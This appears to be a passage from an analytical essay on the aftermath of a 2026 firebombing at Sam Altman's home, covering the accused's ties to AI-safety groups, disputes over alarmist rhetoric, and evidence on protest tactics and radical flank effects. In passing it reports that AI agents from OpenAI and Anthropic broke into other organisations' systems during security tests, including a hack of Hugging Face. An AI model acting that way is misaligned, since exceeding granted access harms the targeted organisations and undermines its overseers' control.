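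Some reports went further than the officials they relied on. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* said federal authorities were labelling the attack domestic terrorism. The US Attorney, Craig Missakian, had said only that his office would treat it that way if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate offence, so the label would mostly affect how investigators approach the case and what sentence prosecutors seek. It would also affect how the public sees other people with similar views about AI.

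Some outlets described another incident that week as a second attack, while OpenAI's spokesperson called it unrelated. Without evidence of a motive, it does not belong in a count of attacks by people who fear AI.

CNN reporter Duffy notes in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that three days before the San Francisco attack, somebody reportedly fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, and left a note opposing data centres. The shooting came after a data centre in his district won approval. People object to data centres because of noise, electricity bills, water use and the look of the buildings, so the note is not evidence that its writer had heard of existential risk. Duffy also mentions vandalism against robotaxis and delivery robots. Attacks like these would be hard to explain if extinction warnings were the main source of violence against the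 AI industry.

### What linked him to the movement

Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord chat server, which anyone can join, and a moderator had given him a warning. PauseAI said he was not a formal member. Both PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack.

Accounts differ on when he was active there. FOX 11 Los Angeles placed his activity two years before the attack, but PauseAI confirmed to Duffy that he had posted in the weeks before it. Both could be right if he joined early and came back. The timing matters because we could learn little about the group from a man who had left two years earlier, but if he was posting recently, its moderators might have had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

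His contact with Stop AI was briefer. Earlier in 2026 he asked in its online forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" According to Stop AI, he stopped posting when he learned that it would. The group does not claim to have removed him, so accounts that say it expelled him are wrong. Its rule against violent talk still seems to have worked as intended, at least in that forum.

He also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. If he did attack Altman, he was partly following the example of a killing that had nothing to do with AI. After the attack, one admirer on X called him and Mangione "heroes".

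People who called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member were therefore wrong in the usual sense of the word, which most readers would take to mean someone who paid dues, attended meetings or took part in campaigns. Discord adds to the confusion by calling everyone who joins a server a "member", including a journalist who joins to watch the discussion.

Fortune's headline for *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) used the label "AI doomer", which is harder to call false. If the document is his, the accused man did fear what AI might do to humanity. But the label covers both an eminent scientist who signs a statement and a man charged with attempted murder, so a reader who learns it from this story may apply it to both.

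PauseAI's defence is sound on whether the organisation was responsible for him. He was not a formal member, any open server will attract some disturbed people, and 34 messages are little to judge anyone by. But PauseAI's ideas may still have influenced him. He evidently sought out places where people discussed the danger of AI, although he may already have been afraid when he arrived.

### The dispute over rhetoric

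Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, told the San Francisco Standard four days after the attack that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" when people spread them. He also thought OpenAI needed to persuade people that AI would be good for them and their families. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, likewise blamed talk of extinction.

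Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected publicly. He called the violence terrible and unjustified and accepted that a few bad actors might have encouraged it, but he thought it harmful to lump all AI critics together as "doomers" and to suggest that they should not voice their concerns. He softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks, because Lehane had also said that people had legitimate reasons to question AI and that the company should be honest about its benefits. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was among those outside OpenAI who rejected the blame.

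Lehane's statement that ideas have consequences is true, but people on both sides heard several different claims in it. One is that warnings about AI gave a man who was already becoming violent a reason to choose Altman. Another is that the warnings drove someone to violence who would otherwise have harmed nobody. A third is that the people who issued the warnings are to blame for what he did. The alleged document supports the claim about his choice of target, but it is much weaker evidence that the warnings made him violent, particularly if he was psychotic at the time.

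A warning is not blameworthy just because it frightened an unstable person, since a true warning can do that too. A doctor who announces that a factory is poisoning a river is not responsible if a stranger attacks the factory's owner. She would share some responsibility if she had exaggerated the poisoning or said that the owner deserved whatever happened to him. Whether extinction warnings are reckless therefore depends largely on whether they are reasonable, and the attack does not settle that question.

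OpenAI also cannot easily condemn the warnings themselves. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. After the attack he posted a photograph of his family and wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He was objecting to how people express the fear, which is easier to defend than objecting to the fear itself.

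One attack is also poor evidence about the effect of wording. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two million people hear the movement's warnings in inflammatory language. If the language makes no difference, each of them has a one in ten million chance of attacking someone, and the chance of at least one attack is about 18%. If the language doubles each person's chance, the chance of at least one attack is about 33%. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after one attack, put the probability that the language doubles the risk at about 65%. A single case should therefore move a reasonable person somewhat towards Lehane's concern but leave a great deal of doubt.

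OpenAI benefits if the public associates its critics with firebombs, and the protest groups benefit if the public sees the accused as a stranger whose illness explains everything. Wolfe's first post is therefore the most telling, since he criticised a senior colleague to defend people who often criticise his employer.

### Which words to drop

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, distinguished warnings that people should remain free to give from words they should stop using. Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that there is such a line, but it is hard to draw one that excludes dangerous language without requiring people to hide what they believe.

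As with sectarian framing, tone is a bad guide to what campaigners should avoid saying. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone cannot soften the claim much without misleading the listener. But campaigners could stop calling AI company staff murderers without losing any information about the danger, and the word suggests that attacking staff might count as defending their victims.

Political forecasts are harder to set rules for. A campaigner may sincerely think that no government will act in time, and a rule against insults would allow them to say so, although this can make lawful methods seem pointless to a frightened listener. It would be better to also ask speakers never to say that lawful options are exhausted while people are still free to vote, sue and organise.

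The alleged document shows that even a good rule could guarantee little. According to prosecutors, its author wrote about AI's danger to humanity and also addressed Altman as a man in need of redemption. Nobody can tell from the text whether the forecast or the moral condemnation mattered more to its author. If the forecast alone was enough, gentler language about AI executives would have changed nothing. A person in acute psychosis may also see a threat in even mild language.

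How moderators and friends act therefore matters at least as much as how essays are worded. Someone who asks whether talking about violence will get him banned gives a weak reason for concern, since people also ask this to learn the rules or to provoke. A moderator could answer the question and then ask him privately why he wanted to know. If he described a plan, the moderator could call the police, as Stop AI's members did about Kirchner.

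### What happened afterwards

Opponents of violence within the movement had predicted that an attack would make governments and companies more secretive, cause safety advocates to lose access to them, and discredit the advocates' proposals. Most of this would not be visible to the public, because officials seldom say why they cancel a meeting, and executives who have become wary of safety researchers can stop replying to them.

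It is hard to show that the security changes visible to outsiders began in April. OpenAI had long encouraged its employees to take off their badges before leaving the office, according to Duffy, and the alarm of November 2025 had already sent its staff indoors. Tighter security would still hurt the movement, because employees who hide where they work are harder for peaceful campaigners to approach and may come to see anyone holding a sign outside as a possible attacker.

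The better-documented events of the following months are evidence against the prediction about access. In August METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved during a break-in at another company. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and ANI reported that Altman had promised to match this. However, companies find technical evaluators the most useful part of the movement, so the evaluators' experience is a poor guide to how companies treated activists.

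Proposals to regulate AI also gained ground. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. At the end of that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing. Still, the violence in April had evidently not made AI safety too disreputable for the companies or the president to endorse.

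Support for AI safety measures grew after the attack on Altman in the spring of 2026, but it might have grown faster without the attack. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, which gave people with no interest in the AI-risk community a reason to worry about losing control of AI. The growth in support is therefore not good evidence that the attack did no harm, let alone that it helped.

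Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that a radical fringe can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. The timing gives this little support. If the attack had frightened companies into concessions, these should have begun in April or May. Lehane responded in the first week by criticising the critics and promising better publicity for AI. The larger commitments came in September, soon after the reports on the break-ins, and the break-ins explain them far more naturally.

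Surveys could separate the two influences better than the policy record can. The useful period runs from 10 April to mid-July, when news of the break-ins began to spread. Pollsters would need to have asked the same questions before and after the attack, about both fear of AI and trust in groups that campaign about AI risk. A person who hears about the attack can trust the campaigners less but fear AI just as much. In that case the attack would have hurt PauseAI without reducing public support for an AI law.

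Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, feared that outcome. He told Duffy that further attacks could damage the reputation of an overwhelmingly peaceful movement, and that PauseAI would "double down" on lawful advocacy. He also argued that peaceful groups must stay prominent because "much darker movements" could otherwise take their place. If he is right, a movement that fell silent after the attack would leave frightened people with fewer lawful groups to join.

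## Protest and mass campaigning

Lawful campaigning can also hurt a cause. A mass movement draws in people its founders did not choose, and a march or a hunger strike may be the first thing a newspaper reader hears about AI safety. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made a detailed case against building such a movement in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He was worried by PauseAI's growing campaigns and by the publicity planned for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which was due out two weeks later. He wanted funders and established organisations to keep well away from attempts to build a popular movement.

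### How a movement could escape its founders

Leicht expects such a movement to go wrong in the following way:

1. Most people who want AI regulated are not thinking about runaway machines. To grow, the movement would have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies, and it would have to do so in simple terms.
2. Members would rally round specific demands and treat any change as a betrayal. But useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand.
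3. Members could not see whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. Nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction.
4. The movement would therefore drift, or people with more popular causes would take it over.
5. Politicians could satisfy it with laws that sound tough on AI but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

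He contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints behind one demand. In his view, AI safety has no demand that big, and requests for transparency rules or whistleblower protection are too modest to mobilize large numbers of people. PauseAI could fairly answer that "pause" is as simple a demand as "leave".

Leicht also thinks that organised campaigning would devalue the support that already exists. He believes the Senate voted so heavily in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws because senators thought the public's opposition was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous months recruiting on the populist right, supporters of the proposal could have traced the phone calls back to a few donors. Politicians care about 5,000 campaigners mainly as a sign of what many more voters think, and the campaigners are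 a much less reliable sign if somebody paid to organise them.

Finally, protests could harm the reputations of safety researchers. Few people follow the technical debate, so outsiders would judge the researchers by the protesters they had seen on the news. Opponents would encourage this association, especially if one donor funded both groups.

Leicht would prefer many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular interest in AI. He points to Encode as a model, a youth organisation that has supported laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups are harder to take over, and their mistakes would not discredit safety researchers. But a group representing artists, for example, has little reason to use its influence to push for a treaty about superintelligence, so this plan leaves the most ambitious safety proposals without a group to campaign for them.

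### The case for public pressure

People who want a mass movement often think quiet persuasion by experts has achieved all it can. A member of Congress can agree with every expert who visits and still vote with the industry, because the experts don't affect whether she keeps her seat.

Suppose that 70% of voters in a politician's district favour an AI safety law, but only 1 in 100 would change their vote over it. If advertising by AI companies would turn 2 in 100 against her for supporting the law, opposing it is safer. A campaign that made another 2 in 100 care enough to switch would make supporting it safer, even if it changed nobody's opinion of the law. Leicht's belief that the public is already on his side does not answer this argument, since the politician has little to fear from supporters of the law who won't vote on the issue.

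The defeat of the proposal to block state AI laws shows that public pressure can work, but it is weak evidence that PauseAI's kind of campaigning works. Leicht notes that PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with the campaign led by Steve Bannon.

PauseAI pressures companies as well as legislators. At a march in London in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) called on the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international rules. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's account of its own work, several volunteers met their members of the European Parliament after a weekend event. The group also hoped to work with one member, Brando Benifei, on making rules cover the systems companies use internally.

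That demand is technical and responds to a newer worry than the public release of chatbots. It suggests that campaigners can keep up with policy changes better than Leicht expects. But these volunteers were a small and unusually committed group, and his prediction is about a movement large enough to swing elections.

### Hunger strikes, marches and blockades

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Four days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London, as Dazed reported. Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Morgan (2026) writes in UnHerd that Business Insider and The Verge covered the protests but neither AI company responded.

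A critic in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, ruled out the strike forcing Anthropic to act. The critic also thought it very unlikely to attract public attention, because AI safety was not about to become a public issue and the news would mostly reach people who already agreed. The critic was right about Anthropic but too pessimistic about press coverage, and did not consider whether a hunger strike might inspire other activists. Reichstadter's strike inspired Trazzi, who went on to help organise a march in San Francisco the following March.

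Nearly 200 people joined that march, according to Futurism. They gathered at Anthropic to demand that Dario Amodei publicly commit to pausing development, then walked to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, which shows how small the earlier ones had been. The London march three weeks earlier drew about 300 people at its peak. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* compares this with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

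PauseAI organised the London march with a new British group, Pull the Plug, whose founders include Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug also disrupts events, and an October 2026 Guardian report, reposted by the website Formosa Deportiva, described two of its actions. At a packed AI conference in London, an activist climbed on a chair and made a speech, and a clip of it received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Weeks later, other activists unfurled a banner at a hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, and shouted while people wrestled them out.

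Stop AI goes further and blocks buildings. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that Reichstadter chained OpenAI's front doors shut on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. He claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat by non-violent means. Wynd Kaufmyn, who also took part, was jailed in August 2026 for blocking the company's entrance. The Guardian report calls her the first anti-AI protester believed to have been jailed for direct action.

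More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, joined him. Later that day members of Stop AI blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four people.

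Four days later, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike at the same building. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that several people fasted with him at Thanksgiving. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found him still there on 2 December, the tenth day of his strike.

Callender announced eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists them:

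- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts its AI work and devotes at least 80% of its cash and revenue to lobbying for a treaty.
- Countries ratify a treaty that halts further AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement within the country.
- Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else.
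- Somebody devises a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health deteriorates past limits he has set.

Only the first seems at all likely to result from pressure on Anthropic. It is less eccentric than it sounds, because the company's share prospectus warned of existential risks. But a reader who reaches the decision theory or the collapse of infrastructure may treat the whole protest as a curiosity.

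Callender told followers that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for 40 days or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. A fast that long could kill or permanently injure him. Campaigners who doubt the fast will work should tell him so, however much publicity it brings them.

### Who joined, and why

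The Guardian reported that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week in the summer of 2026, after news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Sign-ups reached 681, nearly 14 times the rate before the hack, in the week when Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Alarming news appears to have driven most of this growth. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning, which may have added some volunteers, but the first jump followed the hack. The figures are therefore poor evidence that protest wins people over, and better evidence that it helps to have an organisation ready before a shock. Signing up takes almost no effort, so it would be more useful to know how many of the 681 were still volunteering six months later.

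The new supporters do not all share the founders' main fear. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, found that people at a London tube station mostly wanted to talk about cognitive decline in schools and sloppy work in offices, though younger people mentioned extinction more often. A Scottish countryside charity's supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 while it campaigned against data centres. Omni's *Jag tror att folk börjar förstå att något är fel*, a Swedish summary of another Guardian report, lists the environment, surveillance cameras and immigration enforcement among the concerns of people protesting on the day of Anthropic's share sale.

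Pull the Plug's campaign fits the first step of Leicht's argument. *Let People Control AI*, which announces the group's march on 5 December 2026, covers misinformation, privacy, copyright, the environment and harm to marginalised groups, but does not mention extinction. The group wants the government to set up citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who hear from experts, and to carry out their decisions, which could include speeding AI up. Its *About Us* page describes the group as neither against technology nor "anti-AI".

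Some people with narrower fears about AI feel out of place among protesters with broader ones. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) describes mixed feelings about the London march from an attendee who expects superintelligent machines to kill everyone but is otherwise enthusiastic about AI. After the march, members of PauseAI's British branch argued at length about whether to use the word "techbro".

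A mixed crowd at a march does not show that a movement has been taken over. Pull the Plug had its own aims from the start, and PauseAI kept its demand for a pause while marching beside it. Stop AI fits Leicht's prediction more closely. According to Morgan, the group once marched behind a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", but moved away from an exclusive focus on extinction after electing Matthew Hall as leader in late 2025. Hall thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Sam Kirchner, the group's other founder, apparently saw the change as a retreat and walked out of a planning meeting. The group still wanted a permanent ban, however. The change also had an advantage that Leicht does not consider, because apocalyptic slogans may have been causing some of the damage.

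Leicht's warning about astroturfing partly came true. In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government slowdown. But the alleged network consists of political committees, charities, research groups and advocacy organisations, so opponents would have had most of this material even without any protests. Politico had already made similar complaints about congressional fellowships in 2023.

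Protest groups can still affect how believable the accusation is. Pull the Plug's organisers told the Guardian that their backer works in the AI industry and wishes to remain anonymous. A group that campaigns for democratic control of technology should expect questions about anonymous funding, and naming the backer would be the simplest way to answer them.

### Experiments on other movements

Research on other causes gives both sides some support. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on reactions to protest by several movements, including animal rights campaigners, opponents of abortion and opponents of Donald Trump. Participants supported a movement less when its members used extreme tactics, defined as those that observers saw as harmful to others or highly disruptive, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. In five of the six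 experiments, participants also became less favourable to the movement's central aim. This was mainly because they identified less with the protesters. The dilemma in the title is that the same tactics can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

Violence by protesters can even increase support for their opponents. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018), in *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, gave 800 people online a scenario based on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, participants supported them less and supported the white nationalists more. If the same effect applies to AI companies, violent attacks on them would increase public support for them.

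Votes are a harder test of a protest's effect than opinions. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near non-violent protests. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. For this estimate he used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain kept people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, which made it fairer to compare wetter places with drier ones. Non-violent protests had the most influence when police or mobs attacked the marchers. AI protesters have been arrested and ejected from a hotel, which is unlikely to arouse the same sympathy.

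All three studies compare tactics within a movement that observers largely treat as a single group. Many movements have both moderates and radicals, and the radicals can change how people see the moderates, raising or lowering support for them. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants supported a moderate group more if the same movement also had a radical faction. Radical tactics produced this effect, but radical aims did not. The likely explanation is that a group that hands out leaflets seems more reasonable beside one that smashes windows.

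Surveys in Britain found a similar effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. The survey team questioned the same 1,415 members of the public before and after, according to its own account, *Radical tactics can increase support*. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), which reports results that Ostarek and colleagues published in 2024. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

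That is a modest gain, and the study had no comparison group that missed the protests. A United Nations climate conference in the same month could also have increased support for environmental groups. The link with awareness makes the protests a more likely cause but does not prove they were, since people following climate news would have heard more about both the protests and the conference. The Climate Emergency Fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the finding.

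Research on donations found a similar pattern. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect" and studied gifts to seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that moderate groups received more money when radical action was at its height. Much else was happening in those years, so radical action may not explain the whole increase.

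Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, participants considered protest actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. These actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, with larger falls for more extreme actions. They did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

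Nylund and colleagues found a result in between. They had 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain read about peaceful rallies or blockades with spray paint, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The blockades damaged the activists' image but apparently not support for the wider movement. The samples are too small to rule out modest harm. If half the British participants read about each kind of protest, the study would often have missed any effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

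### Why moderates gain or lose

When protesters block a road, people can think worse of them because of the tactic, and better of a group that asks politely for the same thing because it compares well with the protesters. The second effect depends on people knowing that the two groups are separate. If they think the polite campaigners and the road-blockers are the same people, they will dislike them all.

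Suppose that after a blockade, support for the moderates rises by 4 points among people who can tell the groups apart and falls by 6 points among those who can't. If a share *s* of the public can't, the overall change is

4 × (1 − *s*) − 6 × *s* = 4 − 10*s* points.

In this invented example, the moderates gain 3 points if 10% of the public confuses the groups, break even at 40%, and lose 3 points at 70%. The example shows how the same blockade could help a well-known group such as Friends of the Earth and hurt an AI group that few people have heard of.

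Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates who are clearly separate from them, but doubts that AI safety groups could be separate enough, given their shared funders. Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that people easily conflate these groups, which supports Leicht's doubt. PauseAI distanced itself from Stop AI's founders by expelling them, but later made the separation less clear by organising a march with Pull the Plug, a group that went on to disrupt events.

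Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, does not expect PauseAI to gain from other groups' disruption. He called direct action like that of climate protesters who glue themselves to roads "extremely counterproductive". He predicted that it would provoke "an immune response" from society and give AI companies a chance to present the whole movement as criminals. The experiments support his view as it applies to how people see the disruptive protesters themselves. Whether PauseAI would suffer too depends on how many people can tell the groups apart. A pollster could measure this by asking people to match each group with its tactics.

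Mockery in the press can also reach people who would never see a blockade. In the Spectator, Lloyd Evans described an AI protest march with a speech so boring that everyone started chatting, followed by a cheerful chant about everybody dying. The marchers had obstructed nobody, but such an article could discredit both them and serious researchers with a reader who knows nothing else about AI safety.

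### When moderates work for the target

None of these studies concerned AI. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about AI catastrophe, not protests. Several differences make it risky to apply results from other movements to AI protests.

Hunger strikes do not fit the usual definition of extreme protest, because strikers mainly harm themselves. Studies of motorway blockades therefore provide little evidence of how people will react to Callender's hunger strike. Public opinion about AI risk is also less settled than opinion about climate change, so early impressions could have more effect, good or bad. The experiments tested ordinary members of the public, whereas safety researchers depend heavily on a small number of officials and executives.

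The greatest difference from the environmental movement is that many moderates in AI safety work for the companies that protesters want to stop, whereas Friends of the Earth does not work for oil companies. If a blockade outside Anthropic makes the company's safety researchers seem sensible by comparison, Anthropic itself may get some of the benefit. Voters could decide that the reasonable people are already handling the problem and that no new law is necessary. The protest would then have increased support for moderates but reduced support for the protesters' aim.

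Protest might give safety staff more influence inside a company. Executives worried about their reputation could listen more to employees who share some of the protesters' concerns but still want the company to succeed. Employees could equally unite against people who call their work a crime. David Krueger, who now runs the non-profit Evitable, told reporters at the November protest that some Anthropic workers had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", and he doubted the demonstrations would influence them much. That is one critic's impression, and the employees most open to persuasion may not say so to a protester.

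Coxon and Kokotajlo are former employees who know the industry well, so their speaking at a protest gives reporters more reason to take it seriously. But their presence at the same building on the same day as Stop AI's blockade makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish the experts from the people under arrest.

A protest's demand may matter as much as its tactics. Anthropic's safety staff can hardly support people who chain the doors of their office, but they could openly support marchers who want a law that binds every company equally, and some could help draft it.
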